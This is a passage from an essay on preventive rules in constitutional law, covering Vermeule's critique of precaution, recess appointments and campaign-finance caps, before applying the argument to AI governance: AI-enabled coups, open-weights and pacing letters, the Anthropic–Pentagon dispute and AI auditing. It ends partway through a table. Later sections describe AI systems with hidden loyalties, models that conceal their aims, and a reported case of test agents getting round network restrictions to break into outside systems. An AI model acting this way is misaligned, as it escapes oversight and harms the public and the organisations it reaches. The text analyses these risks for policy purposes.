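Adrian Vermeule, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, makes a more general argument against preventive rules in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). He criticises what he calls *precautionary constitutionalism*, after the precautionary principle in health and environmental regulation. The strictest versions of that principle forbid a new product until someone shows that it is safe. Precautionary constitutionalism similarly withholds a power because officials might abuse it. "Brutus", a pamphleteer who opposed the American Constitution, for example, thought it an axiom that people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure them.

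In the chapter *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule tries to make the strongest case for this view before attacking it. One argument is that the designers of a constitution may have no idea how many future presidents will be dangerous. They could then follow the *maximin* rule and choose the arrangement whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong presidency is worth 100 to the country under a decent president and −500 under a dangerous one, while a weak presidency is worth 40 and −100. Maximin favours the weak presidency however rare dangerous presidents are. Designers who could estimate the chance of a dangerous president would choose the strong presidency whenever that chance was below about 13%.

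Another argument is that people may judge risks least reliably when the judgment matters most. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American Communist leaders under a test that weighed the gravity of a danger, multiplied by its probability, against the loss of free speech. The test is sensible in principle, but the judges applied it during the Korean War, when a Communist revolution seemed likelier than it was. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court adopted a much stricter rule, under which a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Vincent Blasi, a free-speech scholar, recommends designing such rules for the most intolerant periods. Judges would set clear limits in calm years so that frightened judges have less room for error.

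### Futile, costly or self-defeating

Many of the objections that Vermeule collects in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* come from Alexander Hamilton. Opponents of the Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime, because a president or a general might use one to seize power. Hamilton made three arguments against this ban.

Hamilton thought a ban on peacetime standing armies would be futile. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both raised troops to deal with insurrections, and a national government that felt threatened would do the same. It would either ignore the ban or interpret the exception for emergencies so broadly that the ban had no effect. Vermeule argues more generally that a precaution is worthless if the circumstances that make it necessary also give people a reason to ignore it and give nobody a reason to enforce it. He applies this argument to Blasi's proposal that courts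 design free-speech rules for the worst times. In 1979, ten years after *Brandenburg*, a judge blocked a magazine article about how to build a hydrogen bomb, without any plausible showing that its publishers intended imminent harm.

Hamilton also argued that the ban would endanger other things people valued, because a country without an army invites invasion. Vermeule calls this a *jeopardy* argument and finds it almost everywhere. For example, the rule that juries must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt protects innocent defendants, but it also frees some guilty ones, who may attack someone else.

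Hamilton claimed that fear of a national army would produce more armies. If the states rejected the Constitution, they would arm against one another, and each would need a powerful executive to command its troops. This is a *perversity* argument, which holds that a precaution can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The modern version is that checks on presidents can lead to fewer checks, because vetoes make reform difficult, frustration builds, and in a crisis the public accepts a leader who promises to remove them. Vermeule admits that the evidence, mostly from Latin America, is disputed. José Antonio Cheibub, a political scientist, argues that unstable countries were more likely to have presidents in the first place.

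Rules that assume every official is a knave, as Hume recommended, may also change who wants to be an official. Honest people may dislike working under such rules and go elsewhere, while actual knaves put up with them. Vermeule presents this only as a possibility.

His remaining objection is that courts can deal with abuses as they arise. In 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall barred the states from taxing a national bank because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". More than a century later, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that the power to tax was not the power to destroy "while this Court sits", since judges could strike down a destructive tax and leave the harmless ones alone. That answer works well for taxes but poorly for a ruler who might stop the Court from sitting.

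### Some abuse as the price of capable government

Vermeule's alternative is *optimizing constitutionalism*. Whoever makes a constitutional rule should consider the risks of acting and of not acting, and choose the rule for which

reduction in the risk it targets − increase in other risks

is largest. The break-even calculation for preventive rules works in a similar way, but it treats the cost of a rule as a fixed sum. Here the cost includes any new abuses that the rule causes. A strict precaution can still win for a particular office. What Vermeule rejects is a general presumption in favour of precautions.

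He also rejects the defence that strict rules make up for biased judgment. Judges may exaggerate the danger from radicals, but people who distrust government may exaggerate the danger from officials, and a rule designed to correct only one of these errors could make the other worse. This is a fair reply to a general presumption, but it is weaker against Blasi's narrower argument. If fear of dissenters regularly increases during wars, judges have a particular reason to commit to strict rules beforehand, even if people also misjudge government in general.

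The optimizing view implies that the best amount of official abuse is greater than zero. Vermeule gives three reasons in *Optimal Abuse of Power* (2015). Preventing every abuse would take a huge number of inspectors, who could abuse their own powers and would need inspecting too. A government too weak to oppress anyone would also be too weak to stop companies from fixing prices. And the economy changes faster than legislators can rewrite statutes, so they give agencies broad powers and accept that some officials will misuse them.

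The same reasoning leads him to defend arrangements in which people judge their own cause. The FTC can investigate a company, approve a complaint against it and then decide whether the complaint is justified. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), cement producers accused of fixing prices objected that the commissioners had already made up their minds. The Supreme Court let the commissioners hear the case. They had learned about the industry by investigating it, and no other agency could have acted on the complaint if they had stepped aside.

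Congress had already settled on a compromise for formal hearings when it passed the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge inside the agency, independent of its prosecutors, hears the case first, but the commissioners can reverse her decision. Vermeule doubts this is the best possible arrangement but thinks it gives some protection to both impartiality and expertise.

His earlier article *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) argues that constitutions can't follow the own-cause maxim consistently, because they must also protect other things, such as each institution's independence. For example, each house of Congress judges disputes over its own members' elections. That invites partisan decisions, but if the President judged them instead, he could choose his own opposition. Self-judging may therefore be the least bad choice when every outside judge is either ignorant or dangerous.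 That problem didn't arise with Justice Benjamin in West Virginia, because another judge could easily have taken his seat for one appeal.

### Appointments while the Senate is away

Vermeule's main example is a dispute about presidential appointments. The American Constitution normally requires the Senate's consent to senior appointments, but it lets the President fill vacancies temporarily during "the Recess of the Senate". In January 2012 Barack Obama used this power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and workers. Noel Canning, a soft-drinks bottler that had lost a case before the Board, argued that the appointments were invalid and that the Board therefore had too few members to decide anything.

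A federal appeals court agreed in 2013, holding that the President could make such appointments only in the break between two sessions of Congress, not during a break within a session. The judges worried that without a clear line, a president could appoint whomever he liked over a weekend or during lunch. They cited Justice Scalia's phrase "high walls" from *Plaut*.

Vermeule thinks this fear was out of proportion, because recess appointments expire at the end of the Senate's next session. The judges also ignored the reason for the power, which is to keep important offices filled. At the time, 41 of the 100 senators could block a nominee by refusing to end debate (a *filibuster*). The ruling strengthened that minority by limiting the President. It might even backfire, because "pent-up frustration" over blocked nominees could lead a president to reinterpret the Constitution and remove the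 Senate's check altogether, as Vermeule warns in a quote from Harvard Law School's article on the book.

He suggests two milder rules. A court could allow recess appointments only in breaks longer than some number of days, based on past practice. Or it could allow them in any break of more than three days, since the Constitution requires one house to get the other's consent to adjourn for longer than that.

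In 2014 the Supreme Court chose something close to the first suggestion. All nine justices held that Obama's appointments were invalid, because the break had lasted only three days. But five of them allowed appointments during longer breaks within a session, and said that a break of less than ten days would normally be too short. This rule prevents appointments during a lunch break but keeps the power for longer ones. It is also almost as easy to apply as the appeals court's rule, which suggests that a rule can be clear without being extreme.

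The prediction of a backlash was only partly right. Frustration over blocked nominees did cause one in November 2013, but it came from the Senate majority, which ended the filibuster for most nominations. Presidents gained no new constitutional power, although a president whose party controls the Senate now needs no votes from the other party to get most nominees confirmed.

### Who sets the weights?

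The law professor Jonathan Turley admires Vermeule's book but not its main conclusion. In *A Fox in the Hedges* (Turley 2015), he complains that Vermeule never clearly defines a risk or explains how much weight each one should get. People can therefore weigh the risks in whatever way gives the answer they already preferred. Vermeule is relaxed about a powerful presidency, so the drawbacks of checking it seem large to him. Turley thinks that one branch taking power from the others could threaten the whole constitutional system, and anyone who agrees could use the same method to justify strict precautions.

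Vermeule more or less concedes that the method is imprecise. He told Harvard Law School that the best anyone could do was to collect the views of several people with sound judgment and roughly average them. That may be true, but the result then depends heavily on who is chosen, and a president who wants more power may think the people with sound judgment are the ones who agree with him.

Turley adds that values such as deliberation and ordered liberty lose something when we treat them as items on a list of risks. Republican theorists like Pettit would object similarly, because they think unchecked power wrongs people even when no one abuses it.

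The strongest reply to Vermeule is that some abuses cannot be undone. The −500 in the invented example might be reasonable if voters can remove a dangerous president after four years. But suppose he could capture the courts and stay for decades, making the loss 10,000. The strong presidency would then be better only if the chance of a dangerous president were below about 0.6%, instead of 13%. Nobody could estimate such a small chance accurately enough to rely on it.

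An optimizer can accept all of this, because a loss that lasts for decades is a bigger loss. But then optimizing and precaution lead to nearly the same conclusions about the few powers that would let a ruler escape correction, such as control over elections, courts or the army. They still lead to different conclusions about recess appointments, which expire. A precaution can also risk irreversible harm, and that counts against it. If Hamilton was right that a country without an army would be conquered, its people could not expect to undo the mistake by voting for an army later.

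### Slow contracts and missing experts

Most preventive rules have more mundane drawbacks. In *The Pursuit of Absolute Integrity* (1996), the political scientist Frank Anechiarico and the criminal-law scholar James Jacobs studied a century of anti-corruption measures, mainly in New York City. After scandals, the city added controls such as financial disclosure forms, background checks on contractors, extra approvals and more investigators, and it seldom removed the old ones. Anechiarico and Jacobs argued that the controls had made the government slower and less capable, while nobody had shown that they made it much more honest.

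In public contracting, rules that tie officials to the lowest acceptable bid make it harder to steer work to a friend, but also harder to favour a builder who did a good job last time. Long forms and late payments put off reputable firms, which can find work elsewhere. Delay may even encourage corruption, because a contractor who needs six officials to sign before it gets paid has a reason to bribe each of them.

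Their book can't establish how corrupt New York would have been without the controls, since there was no otherwise identical city without them to compare it with. Some controls also pay for themselves, as Olken's road audits did in Indonesia. Their most persuasive point is that controls accumulate because a reformer who adds a form after a scandal gets credit for it immediately, while the delays are spread over thousands of contracts that never make the news.

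Rules that make officials sell their shares can also keep good people out of government. A sale may trigger a large tax bill, so in 1989 Congress let officials postpone the tax if they had to sell to avoid a conflict of interest. When Henry Paulson left Goldman Sachs to become Treasury Secretary in 2006, he sold nearly $500 million of its shares under this arrangement. The arrangement is much less helpful to someone who owns a family company with no ready buyer.

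Conflicts that come with expertise are even harder to remove. Vermeule observes that the officials who know most about a subject tend to have a stake in it or an agenda. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to reduce each year how often it let experts with conflicts sit on its advisory committees. Critics complained that the agency was struggling to fill the seats, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2012. For a rare disease, the few doctors who understand a new drug may be the ones who helped test it. An agency could let them give evidence but not vote, which would keep most of their knowledge available and remove much of the danger.

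### A precaution on top of a precaution

American courts have been especially hostile to preventive rules that protect other preventive rules. In the 2014 election, federal law let a donor give each candidate up to $2,600 for the primary and another $2,600 for the general election. This cap was already a preventive rule against bribery, since it applied to all donors even though most are not buying favours. Congress had added a second cap of $123,200 on one person's total donations to federal candidates, parties and political committees over two years. Without it, a donor might get round the first cap by giving to many committees that passed the money to the same candidate.

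Shaun McCutcheon, an Alabama businessman, had given to 16 candidates and wanted to give $1,776 each to 12 more, but the cap on a donor's total contributions prevented it. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down the cap by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts called it "prophylaxis-upon-prophylaxis" and said that courts had to examine such a rule with particular care. He doubted that a donor who could give nine candidates $5,200 each without corrupting them would corrupt a tenth with $1,801. He also thought Congress could stop evasion more directly, such as by restricting transfers between committees. Justice Breyer, dissenting, calculated that a donor could now write a single cheque for $3.6 million to a joint fundraising committee. He expected the party's leaders and candidates to know who had given the money and to be grateful.

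The Court used the same phrase in *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022). Candidates may lend their own money to their campaigns, but federal law let a campaign use at most $250,000 in post-election donations to repay such loans. Senator Cruz lent his campaign $260,000 and lost $10,000 under this rule. Six justices struck the rule down, partly because the ordinary cap already applied to these donations and the government could not identify a proven case of corruption. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that a donation after the election enriches a winner who can now return the favour, rather than helping the campaign.

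If a first rule prevents 70% of abuses and a second prevents half of the rest, the second prevents only 15% of the original total. With the figures used earlier for government posts, a second rule that cost as much as the first would break even at an abuse rate of about 4.4%, compared with 0.95% for the first. But this assumes that the first rule works without the second. If donors can easily evade the first rule, it may need the second to work at all, as Breyer argued.

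The Court's lack of proven cases is also weak evidence, because bribery is hard to prove. Much also depends on what counts as abuse. Roberts counted only an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one, and not a politician's gratitude. In *Caperton*, gratitude for campaign spending was a large part of why Benjamin had to step aside. Justice Kennedy voted with the majority in both cases. One difference is that the Court treats political donations as a form of speech, so it requires a limit on donors to fit its purpose more closely than a rule about who may judge a case.

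*NRSC v. FEC* raised the same question about political parties. Donors can give a party much more than they can give a candidate, so Congress limited how much a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. Republican committees challenged the limits. A federal appeals court, bound by a 2001 Supreme Court decision, upheld them in 2024, and the Supreme Court heard the committees' appeal in December 2025. These limits are easier to defend than the cap in *McCutcheon*, because coordinated spending helps a particular candidate, who may well know which donors paid for it. They are also a second layer, since other rules already forbid donors to use a party to give a chosen candidate more than the ordinary cap allows.

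### When is a preventive rule worth having?

The arguments on both sides suggest that a preventive rule is most useful when abuse is hard to prove, because punishment then deters little, and when abuse is hard to reverse, because a court cannot repair the damage later. They also suggest that the rule should place little burden on people, including honest people, and that its enforcer should not become a greater danger than the person it restrains.

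| Rule | Abuse hard to prove? | Abuse hard to reverse? | Cheap to forestall? | Danger from the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official with shares in a bidder gives up the file | Yes | Partly | Yes, if a colleague can take over | Small |
| A trustee gives up any profit made without consent | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the beneficiaries can consent | Small |
| Courts stay outside a president's control | Often | Yes, if he could otherwise stay in power | No, judges may block good measures | Real, since judges can overreach |
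| No recess appointments within a session | No, appointments are public | No, they expire | No, offices stay empty | Real, since a minority of senators gains power |

The first two rules are easy to justify because they have so few downsides, even though the damage they guard against is often reversible. The ban on recess appointments meets none of the conditions. Independent courts are harder to judge because the reasons for wanting them are very strong, but so are the worries about their downsides and about judges who overreach. A country can reduce those worries by using its strictest protections only to keep any one person from controlling elections, the courts or the army, and leaving most other decisions to officials whom voters can remove.

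## Does the same reasoning apply to control over advanced AI?

Some researchers expect control over the most capable AI systems to become one of the few powers, like command of an army, that let their holder escape correction. A handful of companies, called *frontier developers*, train these systems. Governments buy and restrict them, and want them for military work. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so the case for limiting this control early rests largely on forecasts.

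### Coups without accomplices

A ruler who gives an unlawful order needs people to carry it out. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, and 190 of them voted to end martial law. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out. He didn't do it, and martial law ended about six hours after it began.

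Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove a protection against concentrated power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through a society whatever its constitution provides. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much protection that gives. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the coup needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since they watch one another and tend to join whichever side looks likely to win. A few battalions have sometimes taken a country by keeping the rest of the army from intervening.

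The most direct danger that Davidson and colleagues describe is an AI workforce that obeys one person. They imagine an army that buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both him and the law without deciding which comes first. Some robots would then obey him even when his orders were illegal.

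An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, seeming to serve the public while favouring whoever had shaped it. The heads of AI companies are best placed to arrange this, particularly if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed.

A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves. By the report's estimate, a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that outperforms top human experts by 2030. Someone with sole access could put them all to work on weapons, cyberattacks or political strategy while everyone else had weaker tools.

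If copies of one AI model replaced soldiers, they could still refuse orders, but every refusal would depend on how that model was trained, much as the checks between branches of government depend on one party when it controls them all. Every copy should refuse unlawful orders if developers trained the model to put the law first, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would, but none will if they trained it to put the leader first. Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. But they worry that leaders will press for systems loyal to them, and that a leader who already runs the army or the company may well succeed.

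### Slower routes

A small group might also gain control without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's survey of the problem for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two slower ways this could happen.

One is economic, because large projects have always needed large workforces (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak), and their leaders have had to keep those people willing to work. If AI does most of the work, income will move from workers to owners, especially the owners of the best systems. Democratic governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because happy and healthy people are more productive and pay more tax. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken, even if elections continued as before.

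The other route is the loss of public understanding. People who get their news and advice from AI systems controlled by a few companies may not notice that power is shifting, or may be unable to organise against it. In Hadshar's invented scenario, a company supplies the AI advisers of the council that oversees it. When the president proposes to block the company's merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal does not proceed. The company has a conflict of interest at least as serious as the road official's, but no prosecutor could show which forecast it had influenced.

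A harm rule would be even harder to write for these slower routes than for a coup, because a coup is a crime almost everywhere, whereas growing rich, lobbying and selling popular software are legal. As with persuasion, the law may be able to limit the power even though it can't define the abuse.

Hadshar acknowledges how uncertain this is. She cites AI researchers who estimate a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate all human tasks by 2047, and says that experts disagree about which route matters most. Competition might keep good systems widely available, or the leading company's rivals might catch up. AI could also make governments more transparent. Someone who seized one government would still be far from making every important decision in the world.

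### Would it be too late to punish?

These forecasts justify early limits only if abuse would be hard to prove or reverse, or if ordinary penalties could not reach the offender.

Abuse of advanced AI could be very hard to prove. An AI's hidden loyalty leaves no missing money to trace, and a company's AI may be much more capable than anything its inspectors have. Researchers have built demonstration models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, which shows that such systems are possible but not that anyone has used one. Ordinary misuse by a customer can also be invisible to the developer. The American military has used a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude under a contract that forbade certain uses. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and could not directly see what the military did with the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern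 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

AI systems are in some respects easier to examine than people. Testers can give a model the same opportunity to abuse power ten thousand times, which nobody can do with a trustee, and they can inspect the data and code that produced it. This helps only if the testers have access and are independent of the developer.

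Whether the damage would last depends on the abuse. If a company made its model recommend the company's own products, a regulator could fine it and order it to stop. A coup carried out with advanced AI could be much harder to reverse than past coups. Many countries have recovered from a turn towards authoritarian rule, but the people resisting those governments could strike, protest or desert. Davidson and colleagues expect such resistance to achieve little against a ruler who needs neither workers nor soldiers, and think such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely. If they are right, the rate at which countries recovered in the past is a poor guide to how likely they would be to recover from such a coup.

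Ordinary penalties still reach AI companies. In 2026, American export controls made Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. A company that officials can restrain so easily is unlikely to disable its own punishment, so its *r* is low. For a head of state with a loyal automated army, *r* could be close to 1. A company's *r* might also get that high, but the company would first have to pull far ahead of its rivals and the state.

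### Two letters in July

Limits on AI can create dangers of their own, including more misuse, a stronger rival state and less competition. Two open letters published within days of each other in July 2026 show how hard it is to avoid all these dangers at once.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a letter that 25 companies and groups initially signed. It defends models whose *weights*, the numbers that training produces, are available to everyone. Anyone with suitable computers can run and change such a model without asking its developer. The letter compares this to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed the letter by August. It also quotes the letter's argument that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since people can breach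 or misuse them.

Publishing weights is one way to divide power, because no chief executive can withdraw a published model or keep it to himself. But if the model turns out to be good at attacking hospital computers, its developer can't recall the copies. The argument from irreversible harm therefore counts against giving some capabilities to everyone as well as against reserving them for a few. Publishing weights also doesn't spread the computers needed to run a model, so a group with one data centre would still be much weaker than a company running the same model in fifty.

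If Washington restricted open weights, companies that are already powerful might benefit most. The three most prominent companies missing from the original signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which lead in closed models and had the most to gain from a crackdown, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. The signatories had interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a good reason not to let either side write the rules alone.

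More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the other letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its claim that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for mechanisms governments could use later, not for a slowdown now.

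The employees wanted governments involved because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other, but each would do best by racing while the other slowed, and worst by slowing while the other raced. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, so both race. An enforceable agreement to slow down would leave both better off.

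Countries have the same problem, and no court can make them keep a promise. If the United States held back its developers and China did not, control over AI might end up just as concentrated, but in China. The fear of falling behind can also be an excuse for concentrating power at home. In Hadshar's scenario, the American government responds to Chinese competition by putting every American project under one secret council.

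Critics call pacing a cartel. Under American law, an agreement between rivals to produce less can be a crime, whatever public benefit they claim for it. The word fits a private pact between leading developers fairly well, since they could use the pact to protect their position. It is less fair to the letter, which asks governments to create the mechanism. But a public rule can have the same effect as a cartel if the companies it covers help to write it. Much also depends on whom the rule slows down. A limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders and lets others catch up, while an expensive licence for anyone who trains a model mainly holds back newcomers.

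### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government can use a preventive rule against an AI company. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on military use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company also believed that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

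On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that his department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove them within 180 days.

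Each side could reasonably object to depending on the other. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Nobody elected Amodei, and soldiers would not want to discover a supplier's objections during an operation. Anthropic had turned down a contract term and faced a ban that went far beyond losing the contract.

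Anthropic brought two lawsuits, and the courts disagreed about whether the government needed evidence of bad motive. The designation challenged in California relied on a statute about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Lin ruled in August that Anthropic did not fit this description and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism. She noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

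In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

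According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change a model already in military use.

The majority in effect read the statute as a prophylactic rule, so the Pentagon did not have to wait for sabotage or prove a supplier's secret intent. But the rule is far less predictable than section 208, and a supplier can lose much more under it than an official who has to give up one file. National Law Review warns that it could apply to any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought it would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked, even if the restrictions were lawful and enforced in good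 faith.

Since so many suppliers would qualify, the Secretary can choose which to exclude. During the argument in May, one of the majority judges called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI model. Bray warned that power rules give their enforcers too much discretion, and this rule lets an official single out the company that argued with him.

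In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Blasi's advice to set clear limits in calm periods seems relevant, because judges are least likely to restrain an army's use of AI during a war.

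In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

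### Companies or governments?

The government was much the stronger side in this dispute. It could threaten in a single meeting both to ban a company and to compel it to work, and it also commands the police and the army. One supplier's refusal gave little protection because the government had others. A coup may fail if a few units refuse to take part, but a government that wants AI for surveillance needs only one willing company.

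Companies train the models and learn what the models can do before any official does. They are also best placed to give a model a hidden loyalty, and a government might then install that model in its offices and weapons without knowing about the loyalty. The balance of power could change quickly if one company's systems began to improve themselves and its rivals fell far behind.

The danger may be greatest if a government and a single developer work together and nobody outside can stop them. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralizing all advanced AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. The public could also end up worse off under a rule that restrains chief executives by giving their power to a president, or one that relies on a chief executive's conscience to restrain a president.

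### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The same reasoning applies best where AI raises an old problem in a new setting. A chief executive who decides whether his own company's model is safe to sell has a conflict of interest, however honest he is. A president who alone commands an automated army could escape punishment for using it. Lawmakers can address both situations without knowing whether either person has bad intentions.

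The republican argument is about power that someone already has. On Pettit's account, a ruler with an obedient robot army would dominate citizens even if he never used it. But a company that might build such an army in 2030 doesn't dominate anyone yet, so the case for restraining it today has to depend on how likely it is to succeed.

Those chances are very hard to estimate. Courts have seen trustees misbehave for three centuries, but there is no record of AI-enabled coups. If a successful coup would do $50 trillion of harm, and limits costing $20 billion a year would prevent half of such coups, the limits would break even if the chance of a coup without them were 0.08% a year (20 billion divided by 25 trillion). One reasonable person might put that chance at 1% and another at 0.001%, and no existing data could show who was right. The calculation also leaves out any chance that the limits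 help a rival state or a domestic ruler seize power.

Stepping aside is also much harder for an AI company than for the road official, because hardly anyone else can train a frontier model, and developers in a rival country may not stop when their competitors do. An AI company cannot ask for consent as a trustee can, because advanced AI might affect most people in the world.

AI developers try to choose how their systems behave, something the people who write constitutions can't do for future officials. If developers can make systems that refuse illegal orders from anyone, and outsiders can confirm it, the systems would provide a check that no constitution has had. If the developers fail and no one notices, limits on the people in charge will not be enough. Davidson and colleagues warn that such flawed systems might help someone stage a coup and then take power for themselves.

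Some of the disagreement is about facts that people could find out. If the best AI system stays only a few months ahead of the next, competition will do much to prevent abuse, and strict limits will mostly burden companies that would have behaved well. If automated research puts one project years ahead, courts may have no chance to respond. Researchers can test whether inspectors can find hidden loyalties by planting harmless ones in test models and asking other teams to look for them. Legislators can ask how many military and police jobs AI has taken over from people who could have refused an order. It is harder to find out whether the United States and China could each tell if the other was breaking an agreement to slow down. If they could not, an agreement would mainly restrain whichever country kept its word.

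## Who should check AI developers, and who should pay the checker?

Someone has to find out what a new AI model can do and whether its safeguards work. At present, the company that built the model does most of this testing. It will make money by releasing the model, and its engineers, however honest, are judging their own work.

AI developers can miss break-ins by their own models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a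 fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

To both companies' credit, these facts are public. But an outsider with the same records might have asked about the traffic in May, having no product to launch and no colleagues to embarrass. It is hard to find an outsider who doesn't depend on the company in some other way.

### How accountants dealt with the problem

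Listed companies have paid for their own audits for generations. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and another $27 million for other services. Andersen would have risked both sums by refusing to approve the accounts. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors must hire the auditor and set the fee, so the managers who prepared the accounts no longer choose who examines them. The auditor may not keep the company's books, design its accounting systems or sell it certain other services. This keeps auditors from checking their own work and leaves them with less business to lose.

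The Act also limits how familiar auditors can become with the companies they check. The partner in charge of an audit has to hand it over after five years, although the firm can stay for decades. The European Union goes further by making large listed companies change firms, usually after ten years, though countries can allow longer. American regulators considered such a rule in 2011 but dropped it after companies objected that each new auditor would need years to learn the business. Under the Act's *cooling-off period*, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

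Finally, the Act created a public board to inspect auditors' work, and listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee. In 2023, its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors pick many risky audits on purpose, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, 46% is high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice.

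AI auditors have far fewer established standards to work from. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative hearing that a bill to regulate AI auditors was premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. A supporter of the bill replied that business could not function without audited accounts. Both were right. Accountants developed many of their standards while they were already auditing, but investors relied on some very bad audits in the meantime.

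### The new rules for AI auditors

Lawmakers and companies have now produced several sets of rules, and all of them borrow from financial audit.

| | Must developers use an outside checker? | Who chooses or approves the checker? | Who pays? | Other limits on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
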